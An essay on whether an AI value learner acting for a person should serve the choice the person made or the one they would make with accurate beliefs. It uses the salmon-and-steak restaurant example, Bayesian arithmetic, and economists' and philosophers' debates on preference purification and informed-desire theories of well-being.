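# Whether an AI that learns preferences should honour beliefs people draw from the menu

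## What a menu tells a chooser, and what is in dispute

People often learn something about a set of options from the fact that somebody is offering it. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that studies choices to learn what people want must account for this, because a choice then reflects both the person's tastes and the conclusions they drew from what was on offer. When those conclusions are wrong, the system can act on the choice the person made or on the one they would have made if they had known the facts. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which it should do.

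The standard illustration comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). A man in an unfamiliar restaurant reads a menu offering salmon and steak, and orders the salmon. The waiter returns to say that the menu left out frogs' legs and fried snails. The man wants neither, but he changes his order to steak. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) explain in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* that he prefers steak to fish if he can be confident of the cooking, and that in his experience only good restaurants serve snails and frogs' legs.

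### Choice, belief and preference

The diner's choice is the dish he orders. His belief is his estimate of how good the kitchen is. His preference is how he would rank the dishes if he knew how each would turn out. He would put well-cooked steak above salmon, and salmon above ruined steak. His choice and belief changed between the two orders, but on the natural reading of the story his preference did not. A menu here is any set of options a person faces on one occasion, and a menu-derived belief is one the person forms from which options are in the set. It may concern the options themselves, the market they come from, or even the chooser, as when a buyer assumes that people like him usually spend an amount in the middle of the price range.

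*Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018), a long survey of how to judge policy when people make mistakes, uses a smaller example to separate belief from preference. Norman chooses a sour apple over a pear because he thinks the apple is sweet. Some philosophers would say that he has shown a preference for the sour apple over the pear. An economist would say that he prefers a sweet apple to a pear and has a false belief about this apple.

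The disagreement is partly verbal, but it matters when somebody else has to shop for Norman. A friend who has noted "prefers that apple to a pear" will bring him another sour apple. A friend who has noted "likes sweet apples better than pears" will look for a sweet apple and buy a pear if the shop has none. The economists' usage is more helpful to anyone acting on another person's behalf, because it separates Norman's mistake about the apple from his taste, which he is in a position to know. It doesn't settle what the friend ought to do. Norman will discover his mistake at the first bite, but people can permanently misunderstand the results of a choice. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that judging welfare then requires deciding whether a person's well-being depends on the real state of affairs, the imagined one or both.

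### The diner in numbers

The separation of belief from taste has a standard mathematical form. Let *s* be a state of the world that the diner cannot observe (the kitchen is good, or it is bad), let *u(x, s)* be what dish *x* is worth to him in that state, and let *P(s | menu)* be the probability he gives to the state once he has read the menu. He orders the dish *x* that makes this sum as large as possible:

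Σₛ P(s | menu) × u(x, s)

In the formula, the menu limits which dishes he can pick and is also evidence about the kitchen. His tastes, the *u* term, don't depend on the menu.

Some invented numbers show how the switch comes about. Before he opens the menu, the diner gives a good kitchen a probability of 0.4. Salmon is worth 5 to him whoever cooks it. Steak is worth 10 from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one. Frogs' legs are worth less than 5 in either case, so he never orders them, but they appear on the menu with probability 0.6 if the kitchen is good and only 0.1 if it is bad. When he sees them, Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, gives

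P(good | frogs' legs) = (0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8

Steak now has an expected value to him of 0.8 × 10 = 8, against 5 for salmon, so he orders steak. If the frogs' legs are missing, the probability of a good kitchen falls to 0.16 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.23, so steak is worth only about 2.3 and he orders salmon. With these tastes, he switches from salmon to steak when the probability of a good kitchen passes one half.

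Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, work through a similar calculation, in which a diner remembers good steaks from restaurants with long menus and bad ones from restaurants with short menus. Their diner also switches to steak once he thinks he is probably in the better sort of restaurant. They draw a more radical conclusion, that theorists should give up fixed utilities altogether, because no single pair of numbers for "salmon" and "steak" can reproduce both orders. That seems to go further than the example requires. One fixed number for steak does fail, but two fixed numbers, one for steak from each kind of kitchen, reproduce both orders, as the arithmetic above shows. There is also some evidence that real shoppers reason roughly as this diner does. *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* attributes about two-thirds of the shift in choices between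 menus in one experiment to inference.

### What a value learner would serve

A value learner is an AI system that estimates what a person wants from their choices or statements and then acts on the estimate. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an early one, built for a toy town with a vegetarian café, two donut stores and a noodle shop. The program observes the route that a simulated person walks and computes which combinations of tastes, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation would make that route likely. One walker takes an oddly long route to the café. The walker may have been avoiding the donuts. But if the noodle shop is closed and the walker may not know it, the walker may instead have been going there for noodles. A program that assumed that everyone had full knowledge could not find the second explanation.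 The paper also gives the example of a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model can predict such a person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

Suppose a value learner is the assistant that places the diner's order. The frogs' legs are on the menu, but the kitchen is bad. The diner takes the menu as a sign that the kitchen is probably good and asks for steak. That is his choice as made, meaning what he picked given his beliefs at the time. An assistant that copies this choice orders him steak, which is worth 0 to him. An assistant that keeps his tastes but corrects his probability of a good kitchen from 0.8 to 0 orders him salmon, which is worth 5. Salmon is his informed choice, meaning what he would pick if his relevant beliefs were accurate.

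Economists were replacing people's beliefs in this way before anyone proposed that a machine should do it. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe the usual procedure, in which an analyst estimates how far people's beliefs depart from the objective probabilities, replaces those beliefs with the probabilities, and calls the result "true preferences". Their example, from work by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, is a gambler who bets on a fair coin and thinks that past flips affect the next one. In principle, an analyst can infer both the mistaken belief and the gambler's attitude to risk from the pattern of bets.

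Anyone who knows that the coin is fair can correct the gambler, but the assistant can correct the diner only if it knows something about the kitchen that he does not, perhaps from inspection reports or earlier customers' complaints. An assistant with only the menu to go on would also arrive at 0.8 and order the steak.

Nor does the gap between the two choices always come from too much confidence. A good restaurant may simply not serve frogs' legs, and there the diner settles for salmon when he would have been happier with steak. The invented numbers give four possible evenings:

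| Menu | Kitchen | Share of visits | Choice as made | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With frogs' legs | Good | 24% | Steak, worth 10 | Steak, worth 10 |
| With frogs' legs | Bad | 6% | Steak, worth 0 | Salmon, worth 5 |
| Without | Good | 16% | Salmon, worth 5 | Steak, worth 10 |
| Without | Bad | 54% | Salmon, worth 5 | Salmon, worth 5 |

So on 22% of his visits he orders something other than what he would order if he knew the kitchen. His meals are worth 5.9 on average. A diner with the same tastes who ignored menus would always order salmon and average 5, and one who always knew the kitchen would average 7. Reading the menu improves his meals on average, though it leads him to a worse choice on a minority of evenings.

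### When the inference is sound and when it is true

Whether a menu-derived belief is true and whether the person was right to form it are separate matters, and three cases need to be kept distinct. If the frogs' legs are on the menu and the kitchen is good, the diner's inference is sound and true. If the frogs' legs are on the menu and the kitchen is bad, his inference is sound but false: he weighed the evidence as he should have, and this was one of the one-in-five evenings on which such evidence misleads. ("Sound" refers here to how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Logicians use the word more strictly, for valid arguments from true premises.)

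An inference from the menu can be unsound. Suppose the menu carries a note saying that the frogs' legs come frozen from a wholesaler who supplies every restaurant in the street, including the bad ones. A bad kitchen is then as likely to serve them as a good one, so they are not evidence about the cooking. The probability of a good kitchen should stay at 0.4, which makes steak worth 4 and salmon the better order. A diner who misses the note, or reads it and is impressed by the frogs' legs anyway, has drawn a conclusion that the information in front of him does not support. Economists who follow B. Douglas Bernheim call this a characterization failure, meaning a choice based on an understanding of the options that conflicts with the information available to the chooser. Bernheim and Taubinsky accept that a person can make the right decision for the wrong reason, as this diner does if the kitchen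 happens to be good.

The diner misled by good evidence and the diner who ignored the note both ask for steak in a bad restaurant, and both will regret it. Only the second reasoned badly, but an assistant that considers only the meal they end up with cannot tell them apart. Much of the disagreement about value learners is over whether this difference should affect what each diner gets to eat. Norman's apple could be either kind of case. If it was red and the grocer had put it among the dessert apples, his belief was reasonable but false. If he overlooked a label that said "for cooking", his belief was unreasonable.

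### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

But the diner became famous among economists for breaking a rule that many of them had considered part of rationality. Under this rule, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option should not change how a person ranks the others. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) states it in terms of choices. Whatever a person picks from a set, they should also pick from any smaller set that still contains it. A single fixed ranking of the options can account for all of a person's choices exactly when those choices meet this condition. The diner picks steak from a menu of steak, salmon and frogs' legs, but he picks salmon when the frogs' legs, which he was never going to eat, are removed.

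Few people would call him irrational once they had heard his reasons. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace the apparent inconsistency to the word "steak", which leaves out what he cares about, the quality of the meat. Each dish on a menu is a gamble, and the odds of a good steak change when the frogs' legs appear. The inconsistency disappears once the options are described as gambles. In the numbers above, steak with an 80% chance of good cooking is worth 8, salmon is worth 5 and steak with a 23% chance is worth 2.3, and he follows this ranking on both menus. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) extends the point to whole markets. Where the range of goods on sale carries information about them, consumers who break the simple versions of such consistency rules may be acting rationally.

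But if this defence of the diner lets an analyst put anything into the description of an option, including the whole menu it came from, then "steak from the short menu" and "steak from the long menu" become different goods and no pattern of choices could be inconsistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues grant that the rule is then no longer interesting. The analyst needs some reason for redescribing the steak, and the orders alone do not provide one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, had concluded more generally that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Some of Sen's examples involve no inference, like the guest who leaves the only apple in the bowl out of politeness.

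Kalai and colleagues show that two rankings, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without, are also enough to reproduce these orders. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) still uses the diner to introduce models in which one of two preferences determines each choice. If the two rankings are two sets of tastes, the diner has made no error and a value learner has nothing to correct. Kalai and colleagues suggest instead reading this example as one set of tastes under two beliefs about the kitchen, in which case the diner could be acting on a false belief.

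Value learners have the same problem because a common model of choice assumes the rule. The logit model gives each option a score and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to the exponential of that score. The odds between any two options therefore stay the same whatever else is available. *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a paper about training language models on human feedback, shows that this can produce odd results. If people choose the words "dog" and "cat" equally often, then under the model, adding "feline" gives each word a one-third share, although a synonym for "cat" gives no one a reason to stop choosing "dog".

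A learner of this type that assigned one score to steak and one to salmon could not represent the diner. Shown one order from each menu, it would infer that he is indifferent between the dishes, when in fact he has a preference in either kind of kitchen. Evans and colleagues use the same exponential formula but put expected utility into it, calculated from the person's own beliefs, so their model can account for his switching dishes. With their noise setting at 1 and the numbers used above, the odds are about 15 to 1 for salmon on the short menu and about 20 to 1 for steak on the long one. The learner can then infer that the diner's tastes are steady, provided it can find out what he believed.

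### Four answers

On the evening when frogs' legs are on the menu and the assistant knows the kitchen is bad, it could do one of four things. It could serve the diner his steak, because the order is his to give and his choice is the best guide to what he wants. It could serve him, without asking, the salmon he would have ordered if he had known the kitchen was bad. More cautiously, it could override a choice only when that choice rests on a misreading of information the person had, so this diner would get his steak and the one who ignored the wholesaler's note would get salmon. Or it could tell the diner what it knows about the kitchen and let him order again.

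## The case for serving the choice as it was made

There are two serious arguments for an assistant ordering the diner his steak even when it knows the kitchen is bad. The argument from authority is that the order is the diner's to give, and nobody may replace his beliefs with better ones and then act on the resulting choice. The argument from evidence is that he may know something about the restaurant that the assistant doesn't, so his order deserves weight even if all that matters is how good his meal is. Economists have defended versions of the first argument for two decades, while the second follows mostly from the arithmetic of the menu.

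### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, has given perhaps the fullest account of why a choice might deserve respect without any theory of what lies behind it. Welfare economists traditionally judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which they infer from choices. This method requires the choices to be consistent, and behavioural economists have found many that are not. Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes these failures as systemic. He began his project with a hunch that the case for markets could hold even if people's preferences were not coherent.

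In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Sugden proposed judging an economic system by what it makes available to people. In his model, rational traders compete for profit by dealing with consumers who are not rational, and this competition leads to an outcome that meets the criterion. His book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) distinguishes individual from interactive opportunity. Individual opportunity is the set of bundles of goods a person could obtain at market prices, and Sugden holds that having more of it is in each person's interest. Godden, in *“The Community of Advantage” by Robert Sugden*, quotes him as valuing such sets "without explicit reference to individuals' preferences". Interactive opportunity concerns what members of a group can achieve by trading among themselves. It requires that any exchange they could arrange is either open to them or plainly worse for one of them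 than something that person can already have. A competitive market in equilibrium meets this requirement.

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021), Sugden compares the citizen to a thirty-year-old choosing a pension plan. She can want a larger pension without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise, on her own care or on finding homes for stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend the larger pension without having a view on how she should spend it.

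The account also relies on an idea of responsibility. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, quote Sugden's description of a person as "a continuing locus of responsibility", someone who treats past and future actions as their own whether or not they now approve of them. On this view, the diner had the opportunity to eat steak or salmon and chose steak, so he is responsible for the choice even if the steak is bad. An assistant that quietly orders salmon instead doesn't change the menu, but the diner can no longer get steak by asking for it.

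### The search for an inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists instead treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. In the best-known version, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge*, the standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, attack this whole family of methods, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls "preference purification". An informed choice is a purified preference in this sense, and Infante and colleagues count Kőszegi and Rabin's procedure of replacing a gambler's false beliefs with correct ones among these methods.

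They object that the purifier assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, and that ordinary psychology keeps this agent from acting on them. No one has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Neither price is mistaken just because the difference between them looks irrational.

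They imagine SuperReasoner, who has the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe but has perfect reasoning, memory and self-control, and knows every published fact. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner might do the same. He knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one in front. Correcting all of Joe's errors could therefore still leave him without a settled preference for the planner to discover.

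This is why, on Sugden's view, no one is entitled to replace a person's beliefs to find out what they "really" want. If the inner agent doesn't exist, the purifier is following their own judgement while claiming to follow the person's. They then lose their reason for claiming to be more respectful than a parent who rations a child's chocolate.

The diner is a harder case for this critique than Joe is. Suppose SuperReasoner goes to the restaurant with the diner's tastes. He has read the inspection reports, so he knows the kitchen is bad, and he orders salmon whether or not there are frogs' legs on the menu. Knowing the facts removes the diner's inconsistency, though it may not remove Joe's. Infante and colleagues accept correction in a similar case, where some energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. They say it may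 be reasonable to call this a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, while nothing similar ranks cake against fruit. How well a kitchen cooks is also a fact, whatever the diner infers from the menu.

But the critique has another part, which ought to worry anyone who builds a value learner. A program that explains choices by beliefs and tastes may attribute to people beliefs that they never had. Infante and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles:

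| Choice | One gamble | The other gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second pair | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Strictly preferring both is inconsistent with maximising expected utility. One proposed correction fits a model in which people distort the probabilities, then replaces the distorted probabilities with the true ones. But the experimenter has told these people the probabilities, and if asked the chance of an outcome they had just heard was 1%, they would presumably say 1%. They choose *as if* they held false beliefs, but this doesn't prove that they do.

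A value learner that sees only the diner's orders could make the same error. Perhaps he has no opinion about the kitchen and just feels adventurous when a menu is long. The learner would infer that he thinks the cooking is good, find that belief false and correct for it, and he would get salmon because of a mistake he never made. This is a reason to be cautious about beliefs inferred from choices alone. It is a much weaker reason to serve the choice as made when the person has stated the false belief.

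### Choice as the only evidence

Another defence of choices comes from Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), who argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that economic theory is about what people choose, so only choices can count for or against it. They say brain scans cannot refute the theory because it makes no claims about the brain. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes that the two accept that psychology can be useful in economics.

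Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take a similar view of welfare judgements, in which choices arguably provide guidance "because they are choices", and not because they reflect something else. Preferences and utilities are then tools for summarising and predicting behaviour, and play no direct part in deciding what is good for anyone. An economist who holds this view does not need to know what the diner was thinking when he ordered.

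Even some people who sympathise with parts of this restriction resist it. Schipper, replying to Gul and Pesendorfer, argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* accepts that neuroscience cannot contradict basic economics but holds that evidence about the mind is always relevant to it. An assistant that arranges someone's dinner will often have such evidence. If the diner remarks that a place serving frogs' legs must know how to cook, the assistant has learned his belief more directly than it could from many orders.

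A further problem with using this view to defend the steak is that choices can be evidence of beliefs, even if they are the only evidence. Suppose the diner will pay up to $8 for a ticket that pays $10 if an expert judges the kitchen to be good. If the stakes are too small for his attitude to risk to matter, his choices imply that he gives this a probability of 0.8. Kőszegi and Rabin infer beliefs from gambles in roughly this way. An analyst could therefore follow Gul and Pesendorfer's rule about evidence strictly, find that the diner's belief is false, and conclude that he would be better off with salmon. The rule limits what an observer may use to learn about the diner, but it doesn't settle whether to serve his choice as made. An economist explaining restaurant sales can leave that question open, but an assistant has to answer it.

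### Bernheim's reply and Sugden's answer

Bernheim defended his approach against Sugden in 2021, in a symposium on *The Community of Advantage*. Sugden had compared the method Bernheim developed with Rangel to preference purification, because it sets aside some choices as mistaken. By Sugden's account, Bernheim answered that the method does not assume an inner rational agent. It treats only failures of fact or logic as errors, and does not correct people's direct judgements about what they want. Bernheim also suggested that economists could offer much of their welfare analysis as advice to citizens, which would meet Sugden's complaint that they write for an imaginary benevolent planner.

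Sugden concedes that correction may be "unexceptionable" in cases like one of Bernheim's examples, in which Norma chooses between a yellow box of pears and a red box of apples. She has been told what is in them but misremembers, and takes the yellow box thinking it contains bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one.

In an experiment by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi, people valued the same investment under two descriptions. One stated the final payout, and the other gave a rate of return from which they had to work out the payout. When someone valued the two differently and demonstrably misunderstood compound interest, the researchers treated the value given for the stated payout as the correct one. Sugden objects that a final sum and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same cash flow, like two languages, and neither is the right one.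 He adds that ordinary investors do not first calculate the payout and then consider how willing they are to wait for it. He calls it a kind of elitism to infer an error in someone's everyday decisions from her ignorance of financial mathematics.

Bernheim seems to be right about at least some investors. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $4,320 over thirty years with compound interest, but someone who calculates simple interest, adding $50 for each year, expects $2,500. If she turns the investment down for that reason, she is wrong about how much money she would receive, however the investment is described. Sugden's point still holds for an investor who never forms an expectation about the sum and merely finds "5%" unexciting. Bernheim suggests telling the two apart by seeing who would pay to learn the final sum when they know only the rate, since someone who would pay regards that figure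 as something she needs to know.

Sugden and his co-authors have not abandoned the wider critique since. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, repeats that the ideas of true preference and bias have no empirical grounding. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, discusses Kahneman, the psychologist whose experiments did much to start behavioural economics. Kahneman rejected one theory of hidden rational preferences but later endorsed Thaler and Sunstein's programme. In the 2021 exchange, Sugden holds that context-dependence "goes all the way down", to people's thoughts about empirical matters as well as about what is important in life. The diner's view of the kitchen does depend on context, since it changes with the menu, but the quality of the cooking stays the same. Sugden's reply is therefore less convincing for beliefs about kitchens than for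 beliefs about what makes a life go well.

### Acting for someone whose belief is false

Sugden addresses citizens who are deciding what economic institutions to accept, so his theory doesn't directly cover an assistant placing an order. Someone can also concede that the red box is better for Norma without agreeing that a friend may swap the boxes while she isn't looking. Infante and colleagues deliberately leave aside what governments should do with measurements of welfare, but an assistant has to choose what to do.

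Sugden would let public policy correct an error only if the people liable to make it acknowledge it as one, and this condition is the best guide to what the argument from authority implies here. Most consumers will admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator that makes firms display the important clauses. The condition gives less support to Sunstein's argument for fuel-economy rules, which is that car buyers pay too little attention to running costs. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves believe this. Unless they do, the rules have no basis in anything the buyers have accepted.

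By this standard, whether the assistant may override the diner's order depends on what he would agree to about his own judgement. He may admit that he guesses how good a kitchen is from its menu and is sometimes wrong, and he may have told the assistant to use whatever it knows. In that case, serving him salmon follows his instructions. If he is proud of his eye for a restaurant and thinks inspection reports are worthless, he has given no such permission and should have his steak. This standard is easier to defend than a rule that the order always stands, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when the diner has never considered the matter, which is probably the usual case.

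Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public decision-makers as their agents. People who know that their choices vary with context might still want their agents to respect those choices. That is easy to believe of someone who has grown fond of a mug, but harder to believe of a diner whose agent has found out that his opinion of the kitchen is false. Lecouteux, who helped to write the original critique, has since acknowledged, with Mitrouchev, that the opportunity approach doesn't address cases where people are strongly influenced by things they don't know about and might choose differently if they did. Their examples include aggressive marketing and scents that supermarkets use to alter shoppers' moods. They conclude that it may be too strong to treat every choice as conclusive about a person's welfare.

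Delegation raises a difficulty even for people who respect choices simply because they are choices. Bernheim and Rangel define a person's options by the objective information available to that person. When the diner asked for steak, he was accepting an 80% chance of a good one. The assistant has more information, and the steak it can order for him is certain to be bad. He has never chosen that over salmon. His order doesn't show whether he chose the dish or the gamble, so an assistant meant to follow his choice must decide which.

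Sugden and his co-authors have one way to allow the assistant to order salmon without readmitting the inner agent. They discuss a physician who must treat an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The physician may reasonably tidy those answers into a consistent model and act on it, provided she doesn't claim that the model was hidden in the patient all along. They call this regularisation. An assistant that cannot reach the diner could likewise order salmon as its own best judgement on his behalf. It would then be responsible for the choice, and could not tell him afterwards that he had really wanted salmon. The comparison is weaker if the assistant could ask him.

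### What an observer can learn from the steak

An observer who knows the diner's tastes can infer from an order of steak that he puts the probability of a good kitchen above 0.5. If his beliefs respond to what he has seen, his order is also evidence about the kitchen itself. This argument from evidence does not depend on the diner's rights.

Suppose there are no frogs' legs on the menu. From the menu alone, the assistant puts the probability of a good kitchen at 0.23 and expects the diner to order salmon, but he orders steak. If he has reasoned properly, he must have seen something at least 3.4 times as likely with a good kitchen as with a bad one, since weaker evidence would leave his probability of a good kitchen below one half. Perhaps he has looked at the plates on other tables. Suppose those plates look good on 90% of evenings when the kitchen is good and 10% when it is bad, and he orders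 steak only when they look good. The assistant can then infer from his order that the plates look good, even though it cannot see them, and multiply the odds of a good kitchen by nine.

The assistant may have evidence of its own, such as a poor review that is more likely if the kitchen is bad. Provided that the review and the plates are independent once the quality of the kitchen is fixed, it can combine them by multiplying the odds. The results for the short menu, after the diner has asked for steak, are these:

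| What the assistant takes into account | Probability of a good kitchen | Value of steak | Better dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu only, ignoring his order | 0.23 | 2.3 | Salmon |
| Menu and his order | 0.73 | 7.3 | Steak |
| Also a review twice as likely for a bad kitchen | 0.57 | 5.7 | Steak |
| Also, instead, a review four times as likely for a bad kitchen | 0.40 | 4.0 | Salmon |
| Certain knowledge that the kitchen is bad | 0 | 0 | Salmon |

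An assistant with the milder review would do harm by overriding him. The review counts against the kitchen and he hasn't seen it, but his own information is better. The assistant should combine his belief with its own instead of replacing it. With the stronger review, salmon is the better order even after the assistant gives his evidence full weight.

All this depends on knowing his tastes and how well he reasons. If a good steak were worth 25 to him rather than 10, he would order it at any probability above 0.2, so the short menu alone would be enough to make him order it. The assistant would then be wrong to suppose that he had seen anything else. The diner who overlooks the note about frozen frogs' legs is also confident, but his confidence gives the assistant no information about the cooking.

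The argument no longer holds once the assistant knows everything the diner knew. When frogs' legs are on the menu and both of them have only the menu to go on, the assistant can predict that he will order steak, so it learns nothing from his order. If it treated the order as independent evidence as strong as the menu itself, it would count the frogs' legs twice and arrive at a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.8.

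The assistant does not need to have seen everything the diner saw if it knows for certain how good the kitchen is. On the evening when it knows the kitchen is bad, it gives a good kitchen zero probability, and no number of handsome plates can raise that. The argument from evidence then gives it no reason to order the steak. But such certainty must be rare. A hygiene report from the spring is weak evidence about tonight's cooking, and the chef may have left since the last complaint. An assistant that treats such records as knowledge will overrule people who can see the food.

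## The case for serving the choice a person would make with accurate beliefs

Suppose the assistant has better evidence than an old hygiene report, because a waiter it has good reason to trust has just told it that tonight's cook is ruining every steak. The diner, whose only evidence about the kitchen is the frogs' legs on the menu, asks for steak. The plainest argument for bringing him salmon is that he wanted steak only because he believed it would be a good dinner. A ruined steak would match his order without giving him the good dinner he wanted.

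The same argument applies to larger decisions. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and would have an unhappy marriage. Getting her wish would not benefit her.

But the argument applies only to wants that depend on the mistaken belief. If the woman wanted to marry him because she had promised to, even if it made them both miserable, learning that they were incompatible would not change her mind. Similarly, a diner who has vowed to eat steak on his birthday would want it even from a bad kitchen. So the assistant needs to know why the diner wants the steak, as well as what he believes about it.

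### True preferences, surviving desires and ideal advice

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest from true preferences in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). A person's manifest preferences are the ones his behaviour shows, including any based on factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong emotion. His true preferences are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in the best state of mind for a rational choice. Harsanyi held that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for him, and that true preferences qualify because they are still his own.

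The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the available information that bears on a desire, and the desire is rational if it survives. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy. He meant it to work on things that people want or dislike for their own sake, as well as on things they want as a means. A man who has avoided fish since one bad meal in childhood might lose his aversion by dwelling on how unusual that meal was. By available information Brandt meant, roughly, what the science of the person's own day accepts and what public evidence supports. (Bernheim's test for mistaken choices also depends on available information, but there it is the chooser who must have it.)

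Peter Railton's version is the most discussed. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) emphasises that Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position, not what A+ wants for himself. For Railton, the answer is what is good for A.

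Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie-plus, his informed self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that clear liquids would help him more, so he would want Lonnie to want those. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains how Railton connects this with ordinary learning. Lonnie may happen to drink something clear, feel better, and gradually come to want clear liquids whenever he feels that way. His wants then move towards his interests without any advice from Lonnie-plus.

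### Why Railton's informed self gives advice

On a simpler theory, a person's good is whatever he would want for himself if he were fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson, in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), give a counterexample. Someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the showing times, but his fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. The theory therefore implies that looking them up would do him no good. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. The theory defines something by what would be true in an imagined situation, but that situation changes the thing being defined.

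An informed self's tastes can cause the same problem as his knowledge. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who has drunk many fine wines and now wants an expensive bottle. The actual person has an untrained palate and would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. The informed self would choose the expensive bottle for himself, but he can recommend something cheaper when advising the actual person.

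Shemmer thinks the advice form creates a difficulty because the adviser needs some standard for advising. John may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but that shows only what would suit John. An informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might have a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

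This is a serious problem for a definition of well-being, but much less of one for an assistant that corrects only the diner's beliefs about the kitchen. That assistant can keep the diner's own ranking of the possible dinners and work out which one he would choose with those beliefs corrected, so it does not have to imagine an adviser.

### Correcting one belief and supplying full information

The difference is easiest to see in the formula for the diner's choice, which weighted the worth of each dish, *u(x, s)*, by his probabilities for the kitchen. To make the modest correction, the assistant puts its own probability, *Q(s)*, in place of his and looks for the dish with the largest value of

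Σₛ Q(s) × u(x, s)

After the waiter's warning, *Q* for a good kitchen is close to zero, so salmon ranks higher. The assistant has not changed *u*.

Full information can change *u* as well. Imagine a version of the diner who has tried every cuisine in the world and now thinks frogs' legs are the best thing on the menu, worth 12 to him from any kitchen. He knows that his inexperienced self would find the first plate worth only 2, but would come to love frogs' legs after a dozen plates. Whether he should recommend them tonight depends on how he weighs one poor dinner against years of better ones, and perhaps on whether he thinks an adventurous palate is worth having, but the actual diner has never considered either question.

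Some cases fall between the two. Sobel (2009) mentions a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. If she already wants to eat things she would enjoy, telling her about pineapple is much like telling the diner about the kitchen. If she would enjoy it only after long training, the case is closer to the frogs' legs. The two kinds of case therefore differ in degree, but most of the well-known objections concern cases like the frogs' legs.

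### Whether one mind could compare every life

The best known of these objections are in Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). If a person's good depends on what a fully informed self would prefer, that self must be able to compare all the lives open to the person. Sobel argues that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. For example, a woman who has spent years conducting orchestras cannot then find out what it is like to have known only goat herding.

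Living all the lives in sequence therefore doesn't work. Sobel considers giving the informed self amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a goatherd's contentment may be very different from having it, and the person remembering still has only one point of view from which to weigh the lives. The procedure might also drive the person mad.

Muehlhauser and Williamson set out two further objections from the same article. An idealised version of a woman at twenty-five may disagree with an idealised version of her at sixty, and it isn't clear which should prevail. An informed self who has grown used to near-perfection might also see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

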